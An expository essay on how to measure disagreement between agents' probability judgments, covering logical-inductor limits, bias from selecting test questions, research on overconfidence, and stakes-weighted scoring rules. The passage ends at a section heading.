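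One theorem about logical inductors concerns sequences of sentences that are easy to write down and that the formal system can eventually prove or disprove. On day i, we take the inductor's probability for sentence i, subtract 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and multiply by a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. We then divide the running total by the sum of the weights so far. If this average error converges, it converges to 0. The theorem covers every weighting we can compute efficiently from the inductor's probabilities, as long as the weights sum to infinity.

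The average may not converge. For example, suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that no one can feasibly compute. A sensible reasoner gives each sentence a probability of about 0.5, but the proportion of true sentences keeps swinging because each block is much larger than all the earlier ones combined. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes close to 0 again and again. A second theorem guarantees that the average error approaches 0 if the weighting skips enough sentences for the reasoner to learn each answer before facing the next question.

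For a disagreement score, we need weights with a finite total, such as 1, so that some finite list of questions has nearly all the weight. The theorems instead require the weights to add up to infinity. Every finite list then eventually has a negligible share, so the theorems don't establish anything about any particular list.

These theorems also don't show that two logical inductors agree on a given day. The argument about Dawid's forecasters relied on selecting the days when P's forecast was higher than Q's. The theorem for P covers only selections that are efficiently computable from P's prices, and Q's prices may be too hard to compute. Both inductors eventually approach the right answer on sentences that the system can prove or disprove. On sentences it can never settle, each approaches some value strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorems don't require the two values to be the same.

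Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. So two logical inductors could disagree as much as possible about every sentence for the first million days, with one assigning probability 0 to each and the other assigning probability 1, and both would still satisfy all of these theorems.

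## How does the choice of test questions distort the result?

Results about the limit don't help with an actual comparison, which uses a finite list of questions that someone has to choose. Whoever compiles the list, whether for a school exam or an AI benchmark, usually favours some kinds of question, such as those that are surprising, easy to mark or hard enough to separate the candidates.

The result depends on two weightings. The target weighting, w, is how much each question should count in the comparison. The sampling weighting, s, is each question's probability of being included in the test. If w and s differ, the test can give the wrong disagreement score even when both agents report their credences perfectly.

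### A formula for the distortion

Let dᵢ be the distance between two agents on question i, and suppose that s selects only questions that have some weight under w. The score we want is D_w = Σ wᵢdᵢ, but the test gives, on average, D_s = Σ sᵢdᵢ. Now let rᵢ = sᵢ/wᵢ, so that a question with rᵢ = 2 turns up twice as often as it should. Since sᵢ = wᵢrᵢ,

D_s = Σ wᵢrᵢdᵢ

This is the average of r times d under the target weighting. The average of r alone is Σ wᵢrᵢ = Σ sᵢ = 1, so D_w equals the average of r multiplied by the average of d. Subtracting gives

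D_s − D_w = Cov_w(r, d)

The covariance on the right is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the over-represented questions tend to be the ones where the agents differ most, and negative if they tend to be the ones where the agents agree.

Suppose questions about common illnesses, on which two doctors differ by 0.1, should carry 80% of the weight, and questions about rare illnesses, on which they differ by 0.5, should carry 20%. Their disagreement score should then be 0.18. An examiner who finds rare illnesses more interesting takes half the questions from each group and gets 0.30. Questions about rare illnesses now appear 2.5 times as often as they should, and questions about common ones 0.625 times as often. Under the 80/20 weights, the covariance between these ratios and the doctors' differences is 0.12, which equals the error in the score.

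Asking more questions chosen in the same way doesn't correct the result. It only reduces the effect of luck, which could move the result well away from 0.30 with ten questions but hardly matters with ten thousand. The result then settles at 0.30, and the examiner becomes more confident in a wrong number.

The distortion is zero if s equals w, or if over-representation is unrelated to disagreement. For example, picking questions by the first letter of their first word would probably cause no distortion. Examiners have a good reason to drop every question on which all the candidates agree, since such questions don't separate the candidates, but dropping them would raise the score. The distortion can't exceed the total variation distance between s and w (0.3 for the doctors), because no distance is greater than 1.

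If we only want to know which of two doctors, A or B, thinks more like a third, the error that matters is the covariance of r with the difference between A's and B's distances from the third doctor. A test that exaggerates both distances equally still ranks the doctors correctly, but one with too many questions from A's specialty may rank them wrongly.

If we knew both s and w, we could undo the distortion by multiplying each distance by wᵢ/sᵢ before averaging. But examiners seldom know how likely they were to pick a given question, and no correction can account for questions that have weight under w but had no chance of being picked.

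### Trick questions and overconfidence

The same formula applies to anything we average over questions, including how much people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. Psychologists have argued for decades about how the choice of questions affects that average, and their experiments give an idea of how large the distortion can be.

In a typical experiment, people answer questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people, and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Researchers call them overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage of answers they get right. Most early studies found overconfidence, and rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to reduce it.

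Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed the questions. On their theory, a West German student who doesn't know which of two cities is bigger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, that city was bigger 91% of the time. A student who has learned this from experience will pick the city with the team and be about 90% confident, which is right if the pair was chosen at random.

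But people who write quizzes like questions on which the obvious clue misleads. They ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it's Rome), rather than whether Berlin or Rome is. The student is as confident as ever on such questions, but the clue points to the wrong answer more often. In the formula, the over-represented questions are those on which confidence most exceeds accuracy.

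The remedy Gigerenzer and his co-authors proposed goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wanted experimenters to sample situations from people's ordinary surroundings, as pollsters sample voters. For a study published in 1944, as Koriat recounts in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Brunswik had a graduate student interrupted at random moments during her day and asked her to estimate the sizes of objects around her. Her estimates were very accurate. Brunswik's method suggests a target weighting in which each question counts in proportion to how often it comes up in the person's environment.

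To test their theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. For one set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was bigger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The other set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. In a second experiment, 97 other students answered general-knowledge questions and 210 questions about 21 newly drawn cities.

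| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, selected questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence disappeared for the random pairs in the first experiment and nearly disappeared in the second, although 60 of the 97 students were still somewhat overconfident about cities, compared with 92 on the selected questions. In the first experiment, answers that students called 100% certain were right 90.8% of the time for cities and 72.4% for general knowledge. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no difference. Offering some of them a prize for the best performance raised their confidence slightly but didn't improve their answers.

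After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On average, their estimates were too low by about one answer on the selected questions and about nine on the random pairs. Gigerenzer and his co-authors compare the students to a wine taster whose friend likes to pour him untypical bottles. The taster may be quite confident about each glass, yet expect to be wrong more often than that confidence implies, because he knows his friend's habits. If this comparison is right, the students had some idea of how quiz writers weight their selection of questions, but applied it only to their totals and not to single answers.

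### Were the random questions just easier?

The random city questions were also much easier than the selected ones, and people are generally more overconfident about hard questions than easy ones. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the difference in difficulty alone could explain the result.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors had partly anticipated the objection. They picked 50 of the city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and found the same overconfidence on both sets. (They published this comparison as a curve, without averages.) This shows that people aren't especially well calibrated about cities as a subject. But the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because picking questions that people did badly on also selects for errors.

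A better test draws questions at random from a hard subject. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states. When people judged which state had more inhabitants, they were 75% confident on average and 68% correct. They were also overconfident about voting rates and education levels, and got only about half of those questions right.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, cited a summary of about 25 data sets, all with randomly drawn questions. Average confidence across all of them was about right. But all five sets with at most 65% correct answers showed overconfidence, by 7 points on average, and all four with more than 78% correct showed underconfidence, by 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that overconfidence depends mainly on difficulty and that random sampling doesn't remove it.

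In another experiment, people predicted how students with a given personality profile had answered questions about their habits and preferences. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. The researchers had chosen the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes, so the result doesn't show the effect of random sampling.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 95 data sets with selected questions and 35 with random ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% for selected questions and 72% for random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. To allow for difficulty, they then compared 29 selected sets with 12 random sets, all with accuracy below 70% and averaging 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones.

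Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is an artefact. On a confidence scale that runs from 50% to 100%, someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident, and someone who is always right can't be overconfident. Overconfidence is also defined as confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck on a set of questions makes the questions look harder and the people answering them look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues corrected for both effects in 17 random data sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, a 10-point drop in accuracy went with about 6 extra points of overconfidence. Afterwards it went with only 2, which was no longer statistically significant. They warn that the corrections rest on assumptions whose errors could add up.

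One of the 1991 paper's three authors later varied difficulty while keeping the sampling method the same. He drew random pairs from a list of 286 famous people and asked 100 students either who was born earlier or who lived longer. They got 73.5% right on births and 57.1% on lifespans, and their overconfidence was 3.3 percentage points on births and 5.2 on lifespans. Accuracy therefore differed by about 16 points, but overconfidence by only about 2.

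Both sides seem to be partly right. Sampling questions at random removes most of the overconfidence on average, and about half of it when questions are equally difficult, so selection matters. But people remain somewhat overconfident about hard subjects even when no one has picked the questions to mislead them. The estimate of about half rests on only 12 random data sets, and Juslin had proposed a theory similar to Gigerenzer's, but no one in this dispute has offered a larger comparison.

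### Random, but from which population?

Brenner and his co-authors raised another objection that matters more for measuring agreement. Drawing questions at random requires a population of questions, and it is unclear which population makes up a meaningful domain of knowledge.

Another experiment by the same author from the 1991 paper shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Sixty students in Salzburg compared the populations of American cities. Half saw pairs from the 75 cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and half saw pairs from the 32 cities with more than 400,000. Among students whose pairs were purely random, those given pairs from the longer list were slightly underconfident, with 70.7% confidence and 72.3% correct answers. Those given pairs from the shorter list were overconfident by 12 points, with 73.6% confidence and 61.5% correct answers. Each of these groups had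 only ten students, but the effect was almost as large among students whose pairs depended partly on which cities they recognized.

The cities on the shorter list are closer in size, which makes clues less reliable. They are also more familiar, which seems to make people more confident. For German cities, one clue was right 77% of the time with one cut-off and never with another. Both samples were random and no one wrote trick questions, yet the cut-off had as much effect as the choice between random and selected questions had in 1991.

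Drawing names from a list also differs somewhat from what Brunswik intended, because it gives Munich and Solingen the same chance of being picked, although a West German student would have come across Munich far more often. We could weight cities by how often people encounter them, but Brunswik's method then gives different weightings to two people who live in different places or do different jobs. We have to choose one of the two weightings, or some mixture, before we can say how far they agree.

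### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat accepts that random sampling can remove overconfidence but argues that it can mislead us about whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. People have adapted to their surroundings, so the clues they rely on work for most questions in a random sample.

Koriat gathered 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of what other people would say. On ordinary questions, people were more confident when they were right, but they were more confident when they were wrong on questions that most people got wrong or that researchers had designed to mislead. One misleading question is whether Toronto or Venice is farther north, and most people who wrongly choose Toronto don't feel that they are guessing.

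Koriat then gave 120 students a balanced test, with 62 questions that most of them got right and 62 that most got wrong. They were 70% confident on both halves, but got 69% of the first half right and 31% of the second. If we pick one of a student's right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, the chance that the student was more confident in the right one is about 60% for the questions most people got right, 43% for those most got wrong, and 52% overall. So on the balanced test, confidence barely predicted accuracy, but it tended to be higher when more of the other students gave the same answer.

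Koriat put more misleading questions in this test than anyone meets in daily life, so it would be a poor guide to how far we can trust people's confidence in general. It may be a better guide to how they would do in unfamiliar surroundings, where their usual clues can fail. Either weighting is reasonable, depending on which of these we want to measure.

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, shows that selection can make a perfectly rational person look overconfident. Suppose she is 80% confident in each of 100 claims, and 80 of them are true. If we secretly remove all the true ones, she is wrong about every claim that remains. Removing only half of the true claims is enough to produce the usual findings: 40 of the remaining 60 are true, so she appears overconfident by 13 points, about as much as the students in Konstanz. Dorst concludes that researchers should work out how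 a rational person would do on their particular test before comparing real people with that standard.

### Why agreement can be distorted differently

All these studies measure how well people's confidence matches the truth, not how far two people agree, and the choice of questions can affect these two measures quite differently.

In a 1977 study, only 4.8% of people correctly chose Africa over South America on a misleading question about which produces three quarters of the world's cacao. Two people picked at random from the study would give the same answer about 91% of the time, because they would nearly always make the same mistake. On a question that half of people get right, two people would give the same answer only half the time.

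If every question in each half of Koriat's balanced test had that half's average difficulty, two randomly chosen students would give the same answer about 57% of the time in both halves. Replacing the easier half with the harder one would then lower accuracy by 38 points without changing how often students agree.

We therefore can't use the 9 points from the review by Juslin and his co-authors to estimate how much selection distorts a disagreement score. People look more ignorant and more alike on a test filled with questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. They look less alike when the questions divide people evenly, even if their accuracy is no lower than on a test that mixes very easy questions with very misleading ones.

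### How much a biased sample is worth

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that shows how quickly a small bias can outweigh the benefit of a large sample. It follows from the covariance formula for a finite set of equally weighted questions.

Suppose n of N questions end up in the test, and let f = n/N. Each question has a target weight of 1/N. The sampling weight is 1/n for the chosen questions and 0 for the others, so r is 1/f for the chosen ones and 0 for the rest. Let σ be the standard deviation of the distances over all N questions, and let ρ be the correlation between being chosen and the distance. Since the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for chosen questions and 0 for the others is √(f(1 − f)), the covariance formula becomes

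D_s − D_w = ρσ√((1 − f)/f)

If we draw m questions at random from a large population, the typical error is about σ/√m. The biased sample is therefore worth about as much as a random sample of size

m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

If we choose 10,000 questions out of a billion and the correlation is 0.001, then f is 1/100,000 and m is about 10. They therefore estimate average disagreement about as accurately as 10 random questions would.

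In a population of a billion questions, even a correlation of 0.001 can distort the score noticeably. If σ is 0.3, the chosen questions have an average distance about 0.095 higher than the population's, so a true score of 0.20 would come out as nearly 0.30. A random draw from that population would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.00003.

If we double the test to 20,000 questions and choose the extra ones in the same way as the others, the average error stays at 0.095, so the test is still worth about 10 random questions. It would be worth 20 if the correlation stayed at 0.001, but the correlation rises to about 0.0014.

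As the population grows, the correlation for a test of fixed size has to shrink at least as fast as 1/√N, unless the distances themselves become more alike. Keeping it at 0.001 would wrongly suggest that any finite test of an infinite subject is worthless. With 10,000 questions out of a trillion and σ still at 0.3, that correlation would imply an error of 3, but two scores can't differ by more than 1, so the correlation could be at most about 0.0003. Meng's formula doesn't apply to infinitely many questions, because they can't all have the same positive weight. For those we have to go back to the covariance formula, which needs an explicit target weighting.

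### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. No one can select questions on which the obvious answer is wrong, because no one knows the answers yet. Gigerenzer and his co-authors use this to explain a 1987 result in which people were more overconfident about general-knowledge questions than about upcoming basketball games, although they got more of the general-knowledge questions right. But people can still be overconfident about real forecasts. Brenner and his co-authors give the examples of doctors predicting pneumonia and economists predicting recessions.

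A tournament needs questions that will have clear answers soon. Suppose we care equally about what will happen next year and over the next 20 years. Two analysts differ by 0.05 on the typical question about next year and by 0.40 on the typical question about the longer period. Their disagreement score should be the average, 0.225. A one-year tournament can include only questions about next year, so it gives 0.05, however many it asks. We can't correct this by reweighting those questions, because no long-range question could be included.

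The bias could also go the other way. Organizers have little reason to ask about events that everyone considers certain, so they leave out many questions on which forecasters would agree. They also need questions with clear answers, so they exclude questions such as whether a country will become less democratic, or replace them with something they can check, such as whether it will hold an election by a certain date. Two people may agree that the election will happen by then but disagree about whether the country will become less democratic.

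All the questions in a tournament also come from one short period. Dorst describes an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone who draws one at random and is about to toss it 100 times should be 60% confident in heads on each toss, but will see either 100 heads or none. Likewise, if many of a tournament's questions depend on whether a particular war breaks out, the answers to them may reveal little more than what the forecasters thought about the war.

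We can measure how far two forecasters agree without waiting to learn the outcomes. For example, we can ask two analysts today what they expect in 20 years and immediately compute the distance between their answers. Tournament questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored, so using only those questions to measure agreement restricts the choice unnecessarily.

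## Should a question count for more when more depends on it?

To tell how far a test distorts the result, we need a target weighting, and the choice of test questions doesn't supply one. An obvious candidate gives a question more weight the more depends on getting it right. A disagreement between two doctors about whether a drug is poisonous seems to matter more than an equally large disagreement about when the drug first went on sale. But "more depends on it" can mean several things.

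### Practical stakes and epistemic importance

In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) imagines a man called Bob who writes a Wikipedia article about the history of his front lawn. It covers the average height of the grass, the changing colour of the blades and the mowers he has used. Wikipedia rejects it as unimportant, although Bob has checked many of the claims and they are true. Wikipedia also has articles on alchemy and medieval heresies, which rarely help anyone make a decision, so the reason can't be that Bob's article is useless in practice. Information can also be useful but of no lasting interest, such as how long your brother will be in the shower.

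Levinstein says that quasars have an epistemic importance that Bob's lawn lacks. This differs from practical stakes, and the two standards can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Epistemic importance could also explain why trivial truths seem to count for so little.

Either standard can provide the weights in what Levinstein calls the weighted quadratic score:

Σ λ(X)(c(X) − truth value of X)²

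Here c(X) is an agent's credence in X, the truth value is 1 or 0, and λ(X) is how important it is to be accurate about X. Like the weights in the four-city example, λ can change which of two agents counts as more accurate. To compare two ordinary agents, we replace the truth value with the other agent's credence, which gives the disagreement score with squared differences.

### Stakes within a single question

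The weight λ multiplies every difference on a question by the same factor. But stakes also determine which differences on that question matter.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a disaster that would cost $100. Someone with credence p in the disaster expects to lose 100p dollars without the precaution, so it is worth taking if p is above 0.01. Agent A has credence 0.001, expects to lose $0.10, and skips the precaution, while Agent B has credence 0.02, expects to lose $2, and takes it. The squared difference between their credences is 0.000361. Two agents with credences of 0.500 and 0.519 have the same squared difference, but both take the precaution. No value of λ can separate these two pairs.

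We can instead ask how much worse each agent expects to do by following the other. A thinks B wastes 0.9 by paying 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. B thinks A loses 1 on average by risking an expected loss of 2 to save 1. For the agents at 0.500 and 0.519, neither expects to do any worse by following the other.

This measure can differ sharply from the distance between credences. Two agents with credences of 0.02 and 0.9 don't disagree in any way that matters for this decision, because both take the precaution. If their credences are 0.009 and 0.011, they choose differently, but each thinks the other's choice is worse by only 0.1, since both are close to indifferent.

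### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

We often want to compare credences before we know what decisions people will base on them. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a method that covers both simple choices between two actions and all proper scoring rules.

Each such choice has a threshold t, the credence above which it is better to act. For example, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. We can choose units in which the loss from acting needlessly is t and the loss from wrongly failing to act is 1 − t. In the precaution example, the loss from acting needlessly is 1, and the loss from wrongly failing to act is 99, which is 100 minus the 1 saved by not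 taking the precaution. Dividing both by their sum gives t = 0.01 and 1 − t = 0.99.

Now let ω(t) be the weight given to decisions with threshold t. Someone with credence x doesn't act when t is above x, which is a mistake if the proposition is true. They act when t is below x, which is a mistake if it is false. Adding up the costs of these mistakes gives a penalty for each case:

s(x, 1) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) ω(t) dt

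s(x, 0) = ∫₀ˣ t ω(t) dt

If ω(t) = 2 for every threshold, the first integral is (1 − x)² and the second is x². These are the penalties in the Brier score, which therefore gives all thresholds equal weight. If ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the penalties are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the logarithmic rule. Its weight is about 25 times as large near 0.01 as near 0.5, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes how it grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question corresponds to some choice of ω.

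The same idea gives a measure of disagreement. If two agents have credences p and q, they act differently only when the threshold is between p and q. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that, at each of these thresholds, the agent with credence p expects to lose |p − t| by acting on q. The total is

d(p, q) = ∫ |p − t| ω(t) dt

taken over the thresholds between p and q. With ω = 2, this is (p − q)². With the logarithmic weights, it is the relative entropy, which is 0.016 from A's point of view and 0.041 from B's. For the agents at 0.500 and 0.519, it is about 0.0007 in both directions. The logarithmic weights therefore treat the gap between A and B as at least 20 times as large, while the Brier weights treat the two gaps as equal.

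We can choose a separate ω for each question. Making ω larger at every threshold gives the question more weight overall, as λ did, and the shape of ω determines which differences on the question matter.

### Where the weights on decisions come from

In Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), an agent's ω at threshold t is the probability density of her facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the amount she expects to be at stake in it. For example, the Brier score is exactly right for someone who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if X is true, at a price equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2.

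Real decisions are less evenly spread across thresholds. Levinstein would pay much more for fire insurance if his credence that his house will burn down were 0.01 rather than 0.0001, but he sees no practical difference between one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, the thresholds that matter are near 0.5, because people decide whether to cancel a picnic at roughly that point. Hardly any decision depends on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so that question gets almost no weight at any threshold.

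These choices can change which of two agents is closer to a third. Suppose a reference agent has credence 0.05 in a disaster, B has 0.01 and C has 0.10. The squared differences are 0.0016 for B and 0.0025 for C, so B is closer. With logarithmic weights, the distances from the reference agent's point of view are 0.041 for B and 0.017 for C, so C is closer. If the reference agent mostly decides on cheap precautions against unlikely disasters, she has more to lose by relying on B than on C, because B would skip many precautions that she thinks are worthwhile.

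The choice of scoring rule can also change which of two advisers someone expects to be more accurate. In a case from Levinstein's paper, Alice wonders whether her team won and would adopt either adviser's credence. She expects Bob to have credence 0.25 or 0.75, each with probability 1/2. Carol has a 20% chance of knowing the result and otherwise has credence 0.5. Under the Brier score, Bob's expected penalty is 0.1875 and Carol's is 0.2, so Bob is the better adviser. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's is about 0.56 and Carol's is about 0.55, so Carol is better. But if Carol's credence would be 0.2 or 0.8 and Bob's 0.4 or 0.6, Carol would be better under every strictly proper rule.

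It can also be unclear which question a decision depends on. If Alice distinguishes only between rain and no rain, taking an umbrella is a bet on rain. If she also considers light rain, in which she wouldn't want an umbrella, taking one is a bet on heavier rain, so the stakes belong to a different question. Levinstein has no general solution, but leans towards using the finest division of possibilities that the agent can manage. Two agents who divide the possibilities differently would then assign the same stakes to different questions.

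### Importance that depends on what is true

So far, the importance of each question has been fixed in advance. Levinstein's 2018 paper argues that a question's importance often depends on how the world turns out. For example, Lyndon Johnson nearly lost his second campaign for the US Senate, and losing would have ended his political career. His early life is worth a long biography because he won and later became president, and the facts about it would matter much less if he had lost.

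How much a question matters can depend on its answer. It may matter whether there are exactly eight planets if there are eight, but hardly at all if there are 10,000. A lopsided choice of ω can deal with some cases like this. Levinstein's objection concerns cases where the importance of one proposition depends on whether another is true.

One of his characters, Bill, wants to know everything about the most talented singers and cares little about the rest. How much it matters to him where Beyoncé was born therefore depends on whether she is one of the most talented. Suppose accuracy about her birthplace gets weight 9 if she is and weight 1 if she isn't. Suppose also that Bill thinks great singers tend to come from Houston, and has these credences:

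| Possibility | Bill's credence | Weight on her birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Houston, among the most talented | 0.4 | 9 |
| Born in Houston, not among them | 0.1 | 1 |
| Born elsewhere, among the most talented | 0.1 | 9 |
| Born elsewhere, not among them | 0.4 | 1 |

Bill's credence that she was born in Houston is 0.5. With squared penalties, his expected penalty for reporting x is

(0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 1)(1 − x)² + (0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 1)x² = 3.7(1 − x)² + 1.3x²

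If Bill reports 0.5, his expected weighted penalty is 1.25. The lowest he can get is 0.962, by reporting x = 3.7/5 = 0.74. The squared penalty is proper when the weight is constant, but with these weights Bill expects to do better by exaggerating, because multiplying the penalty for one possibility by 9 has the same effect on the best report as making that possibility nine times as likely.

Another choice of penalty wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose Bill moves 0.2 of his credence from the first row to the second. His credence in Houston is still 0.5, but the best report under squared penalties falls to 2.1/3.4, or about 0.62. A proper rule would have to make 0.5 the best report before and after the shift. Levinstein uses this kind of shift to prove that no rule of this form can be proper if it adds up penalties for individual credences, is differentiable and always rewards getting closer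 to the truth.

This is a serious problem for philosophers who justify coherence by appeal to accuracy, since their arguments rely on proper scores. They could deny that importance varies in this way, but Levinstein finds that implausible. They could also stop adding up penalties for individual credences, but he doesn't know of a suitable alternative.

### Janda's reply

Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, constructs a rule with varying weights that is still proper. The rule adjusts each credence before scoring it. In Bill's case, it replaces a report of 0.5 with 0.74, the number with the lowest expected penalty. It leaves reports of 0 and 1 unchanged and interpolates linearly between these three points. Bill then does best by reporting his real credence, 0.5.

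This is consistent with Levinstein's theorem, which concerns penalties that depend only on the credence, the truth value and the weight. Janda's penalty also depends on a probability function, in this case Bill's, which determines how much to adjust each report. According to Janda, Levinstein makes a proper rule improper by adding varying weights, while Janda himself adds them to an improper rule and gets a proper one.

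Janda also says his rule is differentiable, but its two straight lines have different slopes (1.48 below 0.5 and 0.52 above it), so the penalty is not differentiable at 0.5. A smooth curve through the same three points would easily fix this.

The rule's dependence on a probability function matters more when we compare people. Another fan might have the credences that Bill had after the shift. This fan also has credence 0.5 in Houston, but under the rule built for Bill they would do best by reporting about 0.42. We could build a separate rule for each fan, but then we would measure the two fans' accuracy in different ways. Janda acknowledges that requiring the probability function to construct the rule is demanding.

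### Whose stakes count?

A disagreement score needs weights, though it doesn't have to be proper. If a question's importance depends on what is true, agents who disagree about the world may also disagree about the weights.

Another of Levinstein's characters, Dave, wants to know about the most important problem facing humanity, whatever it is. He most wants accurate credences about the carbon cycle if that problem is global warming, and about crop yields if it is famine. Suppose two agents, P and Q, share this aim and give all the weight to whichever subject concerns the bigger problem. Their credences typically differ by 0.1 on questions about the carbon cycle and by 0.5 on questions about crop yields. P is 90% confident that warming is the bigger problem, and Q is 90% confident that famine is.

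P therefore expects their disagreement score to be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, while Q expects it to be 0.46. They expect different scores even though they accept the same rule for assigning importance and know each other's credences. The true score is 0.1 or 0.5, depending on a fact that neither is sure about.

Taking the midpoint would give 0.30, but the same method would use different weights to compare P with a third agent, because the third agent would have different views about which problem is bigger. We couldn't tell whether P was closer to Q or to the third agent without choosing one set of weights for both comparisons.

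Agreement about the facts wouldn't always settle the weights either. Levinstein allows that some importance may be subjective, and two people can agree about Beyoncé's talent without sharing Bill's interest in talented singers. Practical stakes also vary between people. If the disaster in the precaution example would mean a loss of only 10 for someone, the threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and A's 0.001 and B's 0.02 lead to the same decision.

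Levinstein (2017) measures how good Bob's credences are for Alice by how much she expects to lose if she acts on them while keeping her own preferences. This gives a clear answer because only Alice's stakes count. It also seems right when a patient is choosing between two doctors, since she should use her own stakes rather than theirs. But another patient may have good reason to rank the same doctors differently.

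### Stakes that grow too fast

Weighting by stakes can also fail to produce a valid weighting. Suppose exactly one question in an infinite list will decide something, and question n has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being that question. If the amount at stake on question n is 2ⁿ, then the probability multiplied by the stakes is 1 for every question. This again gives equal weights to infinitely many questions, which can't add up to 1. The gambling puzzle that Park and Jung used has the same structure, since the prize doubles each time its probability halves.

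If the stakes are 3ⁿ instead, later questions get more weight than earlier ones. Stopping after some large number of questions makes the total finite, but the last question then has about a third of the weight and the last ten have about 98%. If we stopped ten questions later, almost all the weight would move to the ten new questions.

Stakes may have a limit, because there is only so much that anyone can lose. A limit keeps the total finite, but the weights still depend on how high the limit is. If the stakes double with each question up to a maximum of 1,000, the first nine questions have 82% of the weight, compared with 43% if the maximum is a million.

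Stakes can also grow too fast within a single question. With logarithmic weights, an agent with credence 0.02 in a disaster expects an infinite loss from acting on credence 0, because that would mean refusing every precaution, however cheap. Levinstein's remark about one in a million and one in ten million suggests that, for real decisions, the weight ω should eventually stop growing as the threshold approaches 0.

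### Choosing stakes to get a result

Anyone who can choose the stakes after seeing the credences can make two agents look much closer together or further apart. Suppose a company wants to show that its forecasts match an expert's. The company puts the probability of a disaster at 0.01, and the expert puts it at 0.05. Each decision in the comparison has a threshold, the probability above which it makes sense to act. If the company includes only decisions with thresholds above 0.05, it and the expert agree on every one. A rival could include only thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05, where the two disagree on every decision.

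The choice of scoring rule can be hard to challenge because several rules are usually defensible. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the Brier and logarithmic scores rank two sets of forecasts, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders. It finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over another.

Using a standard measure doesn't avoid the choice. AUC, a common measure of a classifier, is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports Hand's finding that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to averaging over decisions with a particular distribution of losses from errors, and calls that distribution undesirable. Someone who reports only the AUC therefore adopts that distribution, perhaps without realizing it.

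It helps to choose the decisions first and derive the weights from them. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this in medicine, weighting thresholds unequally with an asymmetric ω that reflects clinical knowledge. As with codes for questions, we should fix the weights before we see any credences, and preferably have someone with no stake in the outcome choose them.

We can also show the result for every threshold. Loveday and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams, which plot forecast performance against the threshold at which people act, so that readers can look up the thresholds that matter to them. For disagreement, we could plot how much a reference agent expects to lose at each threshold by acting on someone else's credence. In the earlier example, the reference agent is at 0.05. It expects to lose by relying on B (at 0.01) only for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05, and by relying on C (at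 0.10) only for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.10, so which of them is closer depends on the decision.

For B to be at least as close as C to the reference agent whatever the stakes, B's credence on every question would have to equal the reference agent's or lie between the reference agent's and C's. This is stricter than the condition for B to be at least as close under every weighting when the distance measure is fixed. In that case, B only had to be no further away than C on each question, and could err in the opposite direction.

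## What can a finite set of questions show about all the rest?

A test can include only finitely many questions, but a few hundred are enough for a fairly good estimate of the disagreement score, even if the subject has infinitely many. To get this estimate, we must first fix a target weighting and be able to draw questions according to it.

### Drawing questions at random

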